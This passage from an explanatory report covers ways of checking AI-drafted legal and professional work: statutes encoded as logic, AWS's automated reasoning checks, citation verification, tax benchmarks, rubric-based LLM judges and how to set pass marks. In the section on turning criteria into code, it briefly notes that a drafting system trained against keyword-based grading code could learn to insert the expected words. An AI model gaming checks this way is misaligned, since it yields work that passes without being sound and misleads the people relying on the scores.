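The researchers repeatedly had to revise earlier rules when they reached later sections of the act. Section 1(3) concerns people who are not citizens under the two preceding subsections, so the program had to record when and under which subsection a person became a citizen. Section 50 treats a man as the father of only his legitimate children, but under section 47 children can become legitimate if their parents marry after the birth. The researchers therefore had to replace "x is a parent of y" with "x is a parent of y on date z" in every rule about parents. Someone who encodes only the section that seems relevant can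 easily miss such changes.

Statutes often give a general rule and then list exceptions. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language built around this pattern. Its designers found the pattern in American tax law, in other areas of law and in other countries. The language uses *default logic*, in which a rule has the form *a : b / c*. If *a* holds and *b* is consistent with the known facts, then *c* follows. For example, *a* might be that a consumer bought goods online, *b* that no exception applies, and *c* that the buyer has 14 days to withdraw.

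Exceptions to a legal rule can have their own exceptions. For example, the right of withdrawal does not cover newspapers, but it does cover newspaper subscriptions. The programming language Catala lets the programmer write the general rule and its exceptions separately and specify which takes priority, so a lawyer can compare the program with the statute more easily.

A program that uses default logic also needs a rule for missing facts. If it treats every unrecorded fact as false, it will classify an engraved coffee machine as not personalised when nobody recorded the engraving. The legal burden of proof often supplies the rule. Under the Directive, the trader has to prove that it gave the buyer the required information, so a program without evidence either way should conclude that the trader did not. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022), a survey of the field, describes a language called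 PROLEG that handles such burdens with default values. Another, s(LAW), returns several answers if the result depends on how an ambiguity is resolved.

### Testing a text against a written policy

Writing these programs takes legal and programming skill, which is expensive. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service in which language models do much of the encoding. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the customer uploads a document of rules, such as an employee benefits policy. Language models convert it into logical rules and a list of variables, and the service shows which passage each rule came from. The customer reviews the rules and tests them on examples.

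A language model translates each new text into values for the variables. The service then uses formal logic to check whether those values are consistent with the rules. It returns a finding, such as valid, invalid or too ambiguous to translate, and the customer decides what to do about it. The mathematical proof covers only the logic check. Language models both encode the rules and translate the text, and either step can go wrong.

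AWS warns in its documentation that a valid result covers only what the policy's variables capture. Its example is a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The statement might pass if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine.

A similar gap could affect the German contract. Suppose the contract requires the seller to *receive* notice of withdrawal within 14 days of the last delivery. Under Article 11 of the Directive, the buyer only has to *send* the notice before the withdrawal period ends. A policy with variables for the number of days and the starting event, but none for whether the notice must be sent or received by the deadline, would pass the unlawful clause.

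The service supports only American English, so the firm would have to test an English version of the adapted contract and check the German translation separately. AWS also warns that documents with nested conditions may not convert cleanly into logic, and the Directive has many of these.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and "up to" makes the figure a maximum. Accuracy at detecting correct responses also doesn't measure how often wrong answers pass. Suppose a firm checks 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong. A check that passes 99% of the right answers and half the wrong ones would pass 891 right answers and 50 wrong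 ones. About 1 in 19 of the answers that passed would be wrong, and the advertised figure would still be true.

Encoding errors also spread further than extraction errors, because a wrongly encoded rule affects every document it applies to, while a wrongly extracted date usually affects only one. Australia's "robodebt" system, which searched for overpaid welfare benefits, had legal errors built into it and repeated them in case after case. The government issued hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts and later settled a class action in a deal worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

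### Legal terms with unsettled edges

Some terms are hard to encode because their meaning is not fully settled. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general terms in law have a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of debatable ones. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a bicycle or a toy car. Someone has to decide whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle before logic can help apply the rule.

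Lon Fuller replied in the same year that even the core of a rule depends on its purpose. He imagined a group that wanted to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the ban was meant to cover this one. If Fuller is right, a programmer can't make a check safe just by listing the clear cases, since an unusual situation can make one of them doubtful. Even under Hart's narrower claim, a program needs some way to handle borderline cases.

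The firm's water filters are a borderline case. The Directive excludes sealed goods that are unsuitable for return for health or hygiene reasons once the buyer has opened them. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in *slewo* (C-681/17) that this exception does not cover a mattress whose protective film the buyer has removed, because the seller can clean the mattress and sell it again. The ruling is less useful for a filter cartridge, particularly one that the buyer unwrapped but never used, because the seller may be unable to clean it.

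An encoder can leave such a question open. Sergot and colleagues did this with the requirement that some applicants be of good character. Their program could output that Peter is a citizen "if he is of good character", leaving a person to judge his character. A check on the contract could report that the clause on filters is lawful if a court would treat an unwrapped cartridge as unsuitable for return. The lawyer would then know what she has to decide, which a program limited to pass or fail would hide from her.

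### When several people encode the same law

An experiment in Australia in late 2020 tested whether different people would encode a statute in the same way. Three legally trained research assistants, who had already worked together on a larger encoding project, separately encoded four exceptions to copyright. Any two assistants shared, on average, about 4% of their basic terms and none of their rules. Before the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on a list of terms, then separately encoded other sections of the same act. This time they shared 58% of their terms but only 1% of their rules.

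The legal disagreement is smaller than these numbers suggest, because a program compared the wording of the encodings. One person may write "if A or B, then C" while another writes two equivalent rules, "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". After the researchers standardised the names and tenses and repaired faulty rules, the share of rules in common rose to 17% for the first week and 39% for the second.

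Some of the remaining differences concerned the law itself. The Copyright Act lists matters that a decision-maker "shall" take into account when judging whether copying for research or study is fair. One assistant encoded them as ordinary conditions instead of obligations. Another treated "research or study" as a single term, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately. The experiment had only three participants and used different sections each week, so it can't show how often lawyers in general would disagree or exactly how much the shared list helped.

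One reply is that disagreement between encoders merely exposes ambiguity already in the statute. Sergot and colleagues argue that writing a law in logical form helps drafters find and remove unintended ambiguity, even if no computer ever runs it. For example, the British act does not state explicitly when an abandoned baby becomes a citizen. The researchers thought the wording pointed to the time of birth, but they encoded the time of discovery because the exact time of birth may be unknown. A programmer has to fill in a date, and so can't overlook this gap as a reader might. Still, the researchers found fewer ambiguities than they had expected, and could usually tell which meaning Parliament had intended.

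Some disagreements between people encoding the same rule reflect unclear law, but others come from differences in notation or from one encoder misreading the law. A better test for unclear law would be to run each person's program on the same made-up cases. Programs that differed only in notation would give the same results. Where the results differed, a lawyer could decide whether one encoder had made a mistake or the law was unclear. This only works if at least two people encode the rule. When one person works alone and picks a reading without recording the doubt, the encoding hides the ambiguity from everyone who later sees the verdict.

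### Checking a citation

Lawyers support claims about the law by citing statutes and earlier decisions. Language models sometimes invent these citations, and courts have penalised lawyers who submitted them. A program can check a citation in four steps, each of which applies only if the citation passed the previous one. For example, the AI system might add a note for the firm's lawyer, citing *slewo* to support the claim that buyers may return opened water filters.

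- **The case exists.** The program looks up the case number in the court's database and compares the parties, the court and the date. It needs all of these, because a model can attach a real number to an invented case. A recent or unpublished decision may be missing from the database and cause a false alarm.
- **The quotation is exact.** The program searches for the quoted words in the decision. A lawyer's own translation from German won't match the official English version, so the program also needs to know which language the quotation came from. A perfect match can still mislead if the words come from a passage where the court was summarising one side's argument.
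- **The case supports the claim.** Someone has to compare the claim with what the court decided. A language model can do this, but its answer is an opinion about meaning. Here the note goes too far, because *slewo* concerned a mattress and left open whether the same reasoning applies to a filter.
- **The case is still good law.** The program consults a *citator*, a database that records how later courts have treated a decision, and checks whether the legislature has changed the provision involved. If a later court overruled the case outright, a lookup may be enough. If it only narrowed the decision, someone has to judge whether the part cited in the note survives.

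The citation of *slewo* would pass the existence check and the quotation check, the second only if the note quoted the court accurately. The note would still give the firm bad advice about its filters. A label such as "citation verified" is therefore useful only if it specifies what the program verified.

A fair test of a citation checker would also report separate accuracy figures for invented cases, altered quotations, real cases cited for the wrong claim, and decisions that courts have since overruled. A checker could catch every invented case but miss most of the misused real ones, and its overall accuracy would still look high if the test consisted mostly of invented cases.

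### Calculating a tax return

Income tax is a useful test of whether AI systems can apply legal rules unaided, because most of the rules are precise and each return has a definite answer. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) tested four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4) on US federal returns for 2024. The cases, all with made-up taxpayers, came from tests that Column Tax, a tax-software company, uses for its own calculation program. Each model received all the information needed for a return and had to calculate it. The researchers compared the most important lines of Form 1040, the main tax form, with the correct amounts.

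None of the models calculated even a third of the returns correctly. They misused the tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged whether taxpayers qualified for certain benefits. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems. The types of mistake are more informative, because a conventional program can look up the tables and do the sums without error, while eligibility may depend on facts and definitions that someone has to interpret.

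The researchers set the benchmark's baseline at 100% because they compared the models with a conventional program that always follows the same encoded rules. The program's answers are correct only if its programmers encoded the tax code correctly. If they had misread a provision, a model that applied it properly would have lost points. A firm that uses such a program to check AI-drafted returns faces the same risk and also needs someone to confirm that the figures entered match the taxpayer's records.

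## How do experts write tests for work that calls for judgement?

A calculation can check the total on a tax return, but not whether an ordinary buyer will understand the withdrawal clause in the firm's German contract. For questions that call for judgement, experts write a rubric, a list of criteria that an LLM judge then applies to the work. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to grade essays. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026) distinguishes rubrics by level of detail. A holistic rubric asks for one overall grade, while an analytic rubric asks for a grade on each of several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric lists statements that are each true or false of the work, so a reviewer can see exactly which requirement a draft failed.

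### From a case to a score

Suppose the firm's lawyer writes an atomic rubric for the contract. She first studies the American contract, German consumer law and the firm's plan to sell water filters by subscription. She then lists what a good contract needs, including things the instructions imply but don't state. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a walking tour for elderly people, which implies rest breaks and accessible routes. Similarly, an instruction to adapt a contract for German consumers implies that they should be able to understand it.

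Each criterion should cover only one requirement. If the lawyer wrote "the withdrawal clause is lawful and easy to understand", a judge would have no clear answer for a clause that is lawful but hard to understand. She gives each criterion points according to its importance. She can also write criteria that subtract points for harmful content.

| Criterion | Points | True of the draft? | Points earned |
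|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer has at least 14 days to withdraw after receiving the last item | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| A buyer without legal training can tell from the text how to withdraw | 8 | Yes | 8 |
| The contract keeps statutory rights (*Gewährleistung*) separate from voluntary promises (*Garantie*) | 6 | No | 0 |
| For subscriptions, the withdrawal period starts with the first delivery | 6 | Yes | 6 |
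| The contract requires the buyer to give a reason for withdrawing | −9 | Yes | −9 |

The score is the points earned as a percentage of the points available:

score = 100 × points earned ÷ sum of the positive points = 100 × 15 ÷ 30 = 50

Only positive points count toward the maximum, so a perfect draft scores 100 and a very bad one can score below zero. This draft would score 80 if the judge missed that it unlawfully demands a reason.

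As with MQM, adding up points lets strengths make up for a serious fault. A draft that failed only the first criterion and contained nothing harmful would score 67, even though its withdrawal period was unlawful. The lawyer can prevent this by requiring every draft to meet the first criterion, whatever its score.

She then has to check whether the rubric reflects her judgement. She picks one old draft she would sign and one she would reject, and has the judge score each several times. If the bad draft ever scores as high as the good one, she has left something out, weighted something wrongly or written a criterion the judge misreads.

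### Twenty clinicians and 823 cases

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) used a strict version of this test. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for Hyperscribe, a program that listens to medical appointments and drafts entries for the patient's record. Of the 823 cases, 736 were excerpts from real appointments and 87 were made up. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, paid for the work and employs several of the researchers.

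Two clinicians worked separately on each case. Each read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different versions of Hyperscribe, and chose the best and the worst. Each then wrote a rubric, typically with five criteria, and gave every criterion a positive weight. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating what the record already contained. An LLM judge scored the best and worst notes three times each. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest.

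Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics the clinicians created passed this test, though some of the failures may have been early versions of rubrics that later passed. The researchers used two rubrics per case, 1,646 in all. On these, the best note scored a median of about 83 points more than the worst. This gap is weaker evidence of the rubrics' quality than it seems, because the researchers had already discarded every rubric that failed to separate the two notes, and the clinicians had looked at those same notes before writing the criteria.

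Notes the clinicians had not seen are a harder test. The judge used the rubrics to rank ten new notes per case for each of seven versions of Hyperscribe. The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the first four versions, the median tau between the two clinicians' rubrics was 0.47 to 0.57. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means the rubrics disagree about one pair in four. The choice of clinician therefore affects which note ranks higher, even when both rubrics have passed the earlier test.

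Clinicians reported that the hardest things to put into criteria were treatment plans, who had said what, and the patient's emotions. The rubrics also had no criteria with negative points, so a note containing an allergy that Hyperscribe had invented would lose points only if a criterion rewarded accuracy about allergies.

### Can a model write the criteria?

The clinicians spent nearly 18 minutes on each accepted rubric, which would cost about $29.50 at $100 an hour. Shah and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3 write one rubric per case, giving it the same transcripts and records but not the notes to be ranked. Each o3 rubric cost about two cents.

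For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, o3's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' rubrics less well (tau of 0.34 to 0.44) than the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. For the last three, o3's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' rubrics as well as the clinicians' agreed with each other, or better (0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.38 to 0.43). By then Hyperscribe was using newer models, and its median score had risen from about 84 to about 95. Shah and colleagues attribute the clinicians' lower agreement to the small differences that remained between notes, and the rest of the change to an improvement in the LLM-written rubrics.

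The second explanation is doubtful, because o3 wrote each rubric only once, so the rubrics stayed the same when the notes changed between versions. All the rubrics also shared the two compulsory criteria, which probably made their rankings more alike. The results show that a cheap rubric's ranking of notes can match a clinician's rubric about as closely as a second clinician's does, at least when most of the notes are good, but they don't show that o3 identified what mattered clinically.

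Zhang and colleagues tested model-written criteria against people's choices between two answers. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers to requests involving general chat, coding, science, safety and following instructions. They deliberately kept difficult pairs, such as ones where the worse answer was much longer or better formatted. Two annotators separately wrote yes-or-no criteria from the request alone, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Seven models then judged which answer was better with no criteria, with criteria they wrote themselves, and with the human criteria.

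Without criteria, GPT-5.1 picked the better answer 51.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Its own criteria raised this to 54.6%, and the human criteria raised it to 82.9%. Across the seven models, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human criteria than with the models' own, and about 27 points higher for four of them. Writing more criteria didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it generated, but reached 75% with two human criteria.

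The models mostly failed to identify what mattered. Zhang and colleagues compared five methods of generating criteria, which recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria. More than half of the criteria each method produced matched none of the human ones. In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human criteria required the answer to point this out and ask for the rate. The model's criteria checked the arithmetic, so they favoured an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked. A model's criteria for the German contract could similarly check whether the return address is complete but not whether the AI system made it up.

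These pairs were unusually hard and mostly came from everyday requests, so the gap could be smaller for routine professional documents. But *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) found a similar weakness in medicine. It used HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, for which physicians wrote criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. In one conversation, a woman is in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit. The physicians gave 8 points for taking the limited resources into account and deducted 10 for suggesting manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself.

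Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, wrote much more general criteria about urgency and arranging transport. It also gave some criteria the wrong sign. One gave −5 points to an answer that "avoids suggesting any home management" of complications without professional care, so a careful answer would lose points. After the model saw the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions, the rank correlation between scores from its rubrics and scores from the physicians' rose from 0.43 to 0.55, though it also repeated itself more. Experts may therefore be able to improve many rubrics by writing a smaller number of good examples.

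### Filtering criteria without experts

Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, argue that enough model-written criteria can replace expert authors. They took 104 questions from users of a financial research service and collected reports on each from ten AI products. Language models wrote 14,450 criteria based on these reports, and three LLM judges then applied them. The researchers kept the 3,687 criteria on which all three judges agreed for all ten reports. They then dropped those that every report met or every report failed, which left 2,600.

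Of the 1,087 criteria dropped in the second step, 1,056 were met by every report. This fits the finding that models tend to write criteria that are easy to meet, but it shows that a program can remove many of them.

Three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, checked 4,052 verdicts by the judges. The average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.69 between judges and analysts and 0.62 among the analysts. This is good evidence that the judges could apply the criteria, but little evidence that the criteria were worth applying, because the analysts decided only whether each report met them. Luan and colleagues accept that their "gold" criteria are reproducible and informative, but not necessarily correct.

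Their second filter makes sense for ranking products but would be dangerous for approving a contract. If ten German drafts all gave the buyer 14 days to withdraw, the filter would drop that criterion, and an eleventh draft that gave only seven would pass. If all ten left out the information about the new withdrawal button, the filter would drop that criterion too, and the test would miss a fault common to every system.

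A less drastic way to save experts' time is to let a model suggest criteria and have a person choose among them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) compared this with a fully automatic method on 100 AI-written product descriptions, 49 of them bad. Four checks based on the criteria a person chose caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while the automatic method's nine checks caught 49%. Both methods rejected 39% of the good descriptions, so neither was ready to use unsupervised. On summaries of medical calls, both caught only a third of the bad ones, so having a person choose the criteria did not always help.

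### Applying the criteria

A judge can misapply even an excellent rubric. With human criteria, the models in RubricBench chose the worse answer in at least 15% of the difficult pairs. Some judges noticed a failure and then ignored it. For example, one rubric required a complete piece of replacement code, and the judge wrote that one answer failed this requirement but preferred that answer for its better explanation. A firm can prevent this mistake by having the judge return a separate verdict on each criterion and using an ordinary program to add up the points.

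*Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,346 tasks in finance, law, education, healthcare and other fields. A language model drafted criteria for each task from the instructions and an expert's reference answer. Experts then rewrote the criteria, labelled each one essential, important or optional, and weighted it from 1 to 10. A second expert reviewed every rubric, and senior experts checked about 30% of the tasks again. Most rubrics had 15 to 40 criteria. The judge can also learn from an expert's marking.

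For 245 of the tasks, experts marked an answer by GPT-5 and explained each verdict. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was given this marked answer before assessing another system's answer to the same task. The researchers hoped the example would make the judge apply professional standards rather than its own stylistic preferences. The rate at which the judge and the experts agreed on which answer was better, minus the rate at which they disagreed, was 52%. If there were no ties, they agreed on 76% of the comparisons and disagreed on 24%. That level of agreement is useful for comparing systems over many tasks, but it is weak support for approving a single contract.

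A judge can also give different verdicts on the same work. Luan and colleagues had a judge apply the whole list of criteria to the same reports three times. About 9% of the verdicts changed at least once, most often on criteria about insight and least often on criteria about following instructions. Shah and colleagues found their judge more consistent. When it scored a note twice with a clinician's rubric, the median difference was zero, although for one note in twenty the scores differed by about 8 points or more.

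### Turning criteria into code

In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) tried to remove this variation by having language models translate each criterion into a Python program. Once written, the program always gives the same text the same score, and anyone who reads Python can inspect and correct it. The fastest set of programs took about 0.009 seconds per comparison, while a language model applying the original criteria took 1.7 seconds.

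Code can also express rules that a sum of points can't. A program that grades medical advice can give points for suggesting alternatives to penicillin only if the patient mentions an allergy to it. A program that grades the German contract could give a score of zero if the withdrawal period is shorter than 14 days.

But the program measures only the features of the text that its code looks for. GPT-5.5 wrote code to judge whether an argument is cogent, using lists of words such as "because", "therefore" and "evidence". Code that looks for these words can pass a bad argument or fail a good one. For the contract, a model might turn "a buyer without legal training can tell how to withdraw" into a search for *Widerruf* (withdrawal), a number of days and short sentences. A clause that told buyers to send their notice to the wrong address could pass on every run. The problem would get worse if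 a developer trained a drafting system to score well on such code, because the system could learn to insert the expected words.

Dhole and colleagues tested the idea on three sets of paired answers, using three models and three ways of writing the programs. The table shows how often each method ranked the better answer higher.

| Test set | Pairs | Written criteria, applied by a language model | Criteria in code, nine versions | GPT-5.5 without criteria |
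|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health advice) | 255 | 52% | 40–53% | 64% |
| ArgQuality (arguments) | 94 | 76% | 67–91% | 90% |
| HelpSteer (general requests) | 300 | 62% | 58–75% | 79% |

The best programs beat the written criteria on all three sets, but choosing among the nine versions would require a set of already graded answers. The comparison also depends on how the judge scores the criteria. On the arguments, Qwen3-14B was right 65% of the time when it gave yes-or-no verdicts and 90% when it scored the same criteria from 1 to 10, which almost equals the best program's accuracy. The difference is partly because yes-or-no verdicts on a few broad criteria often produced ties.

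All three tests used between 5 and 14 general criteria, such as accuracy, clarity or completeness, rather than the physicians' detailed criteria for each conversation. The poor results on health advice therefore don't rule out using code for narrower questions. Detailed criteria would give a program something definite to look for, such as a named drug or a number of days. But every case would need new code, which would reduce the saving.

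The programs can also contain ordinary programming errors. In one that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to assess accuracy, the maximum score was 20 but the parts added up to 19, so no answer could get full marks. A person can find and fix that mistake by reading the code, but a language model's tendency to be slightly too strict is much harder to find and fix.

### Criteria drift

So far, the lawyer has known what she wants before the judge starts work, but Shankar and colleagues found that people often work this out while grading. They asked nine people who build products with language models to create checks for a simple task in which a model picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets and described them. The participants used EvalGen, a program that suggested criteria, collected their grades and showed how well each check matched those grades.

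As the participants graded, they added criteria, changed what existing ones meant and sometimes revised earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Grading the work helps people decide on the criteria they need to grade it. One participant who graded first found "some rules that aren't included in the prompt". Another, who had started with the criteria, concluded that everyone should have to look at 20 examples first.

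The lawyer could have the same experience. Her rubric requires that an ordinary buyer can tell how to withdraw. After approving several drafts, she reads one that explains the steps clearly but puts them on the last page under "Miscellaneous". She realises that the position of the clause matters and adds a criterion for it. The drafts she has already approved may fail the new criterion, so she has to recheck them.

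This kind of drift improves the standard, because the lawyer has noticed something that matters to buyers. Drift can also weaken the standard. If every draft has the same stiff, translated style, she may get used to it and stop marking it as a fault. The rubric would then describe what the AI system usually produces instead of what a good German contract requires. The study of nine volunteers can't show which kind of drift is more common, because each volunteer had at most 40 minutes and the task had no established professional standard.

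Drift should matter less where something outside the drafts sets the criterion. The minimum of 14 days comes from the law, so reading more drafts shouldn't change the lawyer's mind about it. Criteria such as clarity and completeness leave more to her judgement and are more likely to shift.

In the clinical study, Shah's clinicians compared several notes before writing their criteria, so they could include faults that they might not have foreseen. But criteria written from examples may fit those examples too closely. For RubricBench, Zhang's annotators instead wrote their criteria without seeing the answers, so they could not adjust the criteria to favour one answer, though criteria written this way may miss unexpected faults.

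A firm can combine the two. The lawyer can write the first criteria from the law and the firm's needs, then revise them while reading a batch of drafts. She should record the reason for each change, particularly when she removes or relaxes a criterion. The firm then stops changing the criteria and tests them on drafts that she did not use to write them. If she later finds another fault that matters, she can add a criterion for it and have the judge score the old drafts again, which takes little work. Without rescoring, the firm can't tell whether scores rose because the contracts improved or because the rubric became easier.

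Never changing the list would also have a drawback. In the last three versions of Hyperscribe, at least a quarter of the scores were 100, so the rubrics could no longer distinguish among those notes. Someone would have to read them to find out whether they were all excellent or had faults that no criterion covered.

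## Where should the pass mark be set?

To turn scores into verdicts, someone must choose a *pass mark*, the lowest score at which the firm accepts the work. A higher pass mark stops more faulty contracts but also flags more sound ones. The right pass mark depends on how many contracts are faulty and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose the AI system has drafted 1,000 contracts and 100 of them contain a serious fault. The check flags 80 of the faulty contracts and 45 of the 900 sound ones. The other 875 pass, and 20 of them are faulty, so a contract that passes has a 2.3% chance of containing a serious fault, compared with 10% before the check. Of the 125 flagged contracts, 80 (64%) are faulty.

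These percentages change with the *base rate*, the share of all checked contracts that are faulty. The table assumes the check still flags 80% of faulty contracts and 5% of sound ones.

| Faulty contracts per 1,000 | Flagged | Share of flagged contracts that are faulty | Passed | Share of passed contracts that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65 | 25% | 935 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 125 | 64% | 875 | 2.3% |
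| 300 | 275 | 87% | 725 | 8.3% |

In the first row, three out of four flags are false alarms because the drafts have got better, though a lawyer might think the check had got worse. A vendor can truthfully advertise that its check detects 80% of faults, yet at a firm with poor drafts, one in twelve contracts that pass will still have a serious fault.

The first row may also be too optimistic, because better drafts can be harder to check. In *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, Garland and Berger (2026) tested programs that score machine translations without a human reference. They measured how well each program's scores separated segments with errors from segments without, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. One program, MetricX-23-QE, reached 0.81 on the weakest of three Chinese-to-English translation systems but only 0.72 on the strongest.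 Garland and Berger attribute the difference to better systems making subtler errors. If the check in the first row caught 60% of the faulty contracts instead of 80%, the faulty share of the contracts that passed would double to about 0.9%.

### Weighing a missed fault against a needless review

Let *p* be the probability that a contract is faulty, given the check's result. *C_alarm* is the cost of having an expert review a sound contract, and *C_miss* is the extra cost of publishing a faulty contract instead of having an expert catch the fault. If the firm sends the contract to an expert, it wastes the review with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × C_alarm. If it publishes without a review, its expected loss is *p* × C_miss. The review is worth having when

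p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_alarm

which rearranges to

p > C_alarm ÷ (C_alarm + C_miss)

If a missed fault costs 20 times as much as a needless review, the lawyer should review any contract with more than a 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%, risk of being faulty. When 100 of every 1,000 contracts are faulty, those that pass the test have a 2.3% risk, so the firm should publish them and send the flagged ones to the lawyer.

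If 300 of every 1,000 contracts are faulty, 8.3% of those that pass the check are still faulty, so the lawyer should read everything. Following the check would be as bad as 1,235 needless reviews (35 false alarms, plus 60 missed faults that each count as 20 needless reviews), while reading every contract would mean only 700. With this check and this weighting, reading everything becomes the better choice when more than about 19% of contracts are faulty. The check then no longer saves the lawyer any reading, although its marks may still help her find the faults.

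The rule assumes that the expert finds every fault. If a review costs €100 and a published fault costs €2,100, the rule gives the same cutoff of 4.8%. If the expert finds only 70% of faults, each review prevents less harm and the cutoff rises to 6.8%.

It also assumes that all missed faults are equally harmful, which Garland and Berger acknowledge is only an approximation. A contract that unlawfully shortens the withdrawal period may affect every buyer, while a wrong date format may affect none. If the check reports each kind of fault separately, the firm can use a different cut for each. The cut is about 1% for a fault that, if missed, does 100 times as much harm as a needless review.

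### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost rule requires a probability, but many checks return a score that can be mistaken for one. A contract that an LLM judge scores 96 out of 100 does not necessarily have a 4% chance of being faulty. Predicted probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 5% of contracts with a predicted risk of 5% turn out to be faulty.

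A program can rank contracts well and still be badly calibrated. If it reported exactly half the true risk of every contract, the riskiest contracts would still rank highest, so a test of its ranking would not detect the error. But it would report a true risk of 8% as 4%, which is below the cut of 4.8%, and the firm would publish the contract without a review.

A firm can still choose a pass mark for an uncalibrated score if experts have already judged a sample of the same kind of work. Garland and Berger sort the sample by score and count how many faulty and sound segments fall on each side of every possible pass mark. In their example, six of ten segments contain errors. If reviewers read only the segments that score 93 or less, they read three and leave four faulty ones unread. To leave only one unread, they have to read the eight that score 99 or less. The last faulty segment has a perfect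 score of 100, so they would have to read everything to catch it.

The best pass mark then depends on the costs. In another of Garland and Berger's examples, one segment in six contains an error, and a missed error costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Of 600 segments, 100 are faulty and 500 are sound. Flagging another 1% of the sound segments adds five needless reviews, while catching another 1% of the faulty ones prevents one miss, which would cost as much as ten needless reviews. The firm should therefore raise the pass mark until flagging another 1% of the sound segments would catch less than another 0.5% of the faulty ones.

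The sample has to resemble the work the firm will check. For translations, Garland and Berger require the same language pair, subject area, text type and translator, whether human or machine. A new version of the AI system may therefore need a new sample. They also suggest at least roughly 50 faulty and 50 sound items. If 10% of the contracts are faulty, a lawyer has to read about 500 to find 50 faulty ones.

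Even that sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the check misses 10 of the 50 faulty contracts, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 10% to 34%, so the risk after a pass, estimated at 2.3%, could be from about 1.2% to 3.8%. The firm can still publish the contracts that pass, because the whole range is below the 4.8% cut, but it could not be so confident if the cut were 3%.

The experts who judge the sample can make mistakes too. Garland and Berger relied on one set of human ratings and warn that inconsistencies in it may have affected their results. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of translations of the ancient physician Galen, at least two experts marked each of 60 machine translations and discussed every disagreement until they settled it. This removes many individual mistakes but at least doubles the work.

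*Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions* (Giovannotti, 2023) presents a method that shows the uncertainty in each score by returning a range instead of a single number. The user chooses how often the range should contain the true quality score, for example 90% of the time. A firm could then publish a translation only if the whole range is above the pass mark. The method guarantees the chosen rate only on average over many translations, and only if new translations resemble those used to set it up, so the firm still needs a suitable sample.

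### How translators set their limits

Professions usually set a pass mark by asking experienced people how many errors they would accept, and rarely derive it from measured costs. In MQM, each error adds penalty points according to its type and severity, and the client decides how many points to accept per 1,000 words. Lommel and colleagues give examples of a client who accepts 5 points in a legal translation and one who accepts 28 in technical help written by users for other users. Those limits correspond to raw scores of 99.5 and 97.2.

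The calibrated MQM score puts every such limit at the same round number, such as 90. Calibration in this sense has nothing to do with probabilities:

calibrated score = 100 − penalty points per 1,000 words × (100 − pass mark) ÷ tolerated points

The firm's German contract had 16 penalty points in 1,000 words. With a pass mark of 90 and a tolerance of 5 points, the contract scores 100 − 16 × 10 ÷ 5 = 68 and fails. With a tolerance of 28 points, it scores 94 and passes.

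Lommel and colleagues also describe how one organisation found its tolerance. Its evaluators had long marked errors but decided separately, on their overall impression, whether each translation was acceptable. Some translations with two or three errors had failed, while others with twenty had passed. The organisation calculated the average number of errors at which translations became unacceptable, tried several sets of weights to find the one closest to that limit, and tested it on new translations. It still asks evaluators whether the result matches their impression. This method makes the pass mark consistent with the evaluators' past judgement, but it can't show whether that judgement was too strict or too lenient for the people who used the translations.

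LETRINT, a University of Geneva research project on legal translation in international institutions, links its penalty points to descriptions of quality levels. *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics* (Prieto Ramos, 2023) assigns 1 point to a minor error, 2 to a significant one, 3 to a major one and 5 to a critical one. A critical error may also disqualify the translation outright.

| Penalty points per 1,000 words | Level | Use |
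|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Excellent | Fit for publication |
| 1 to 3.99 | Acceptable | Fit for publication if needed |
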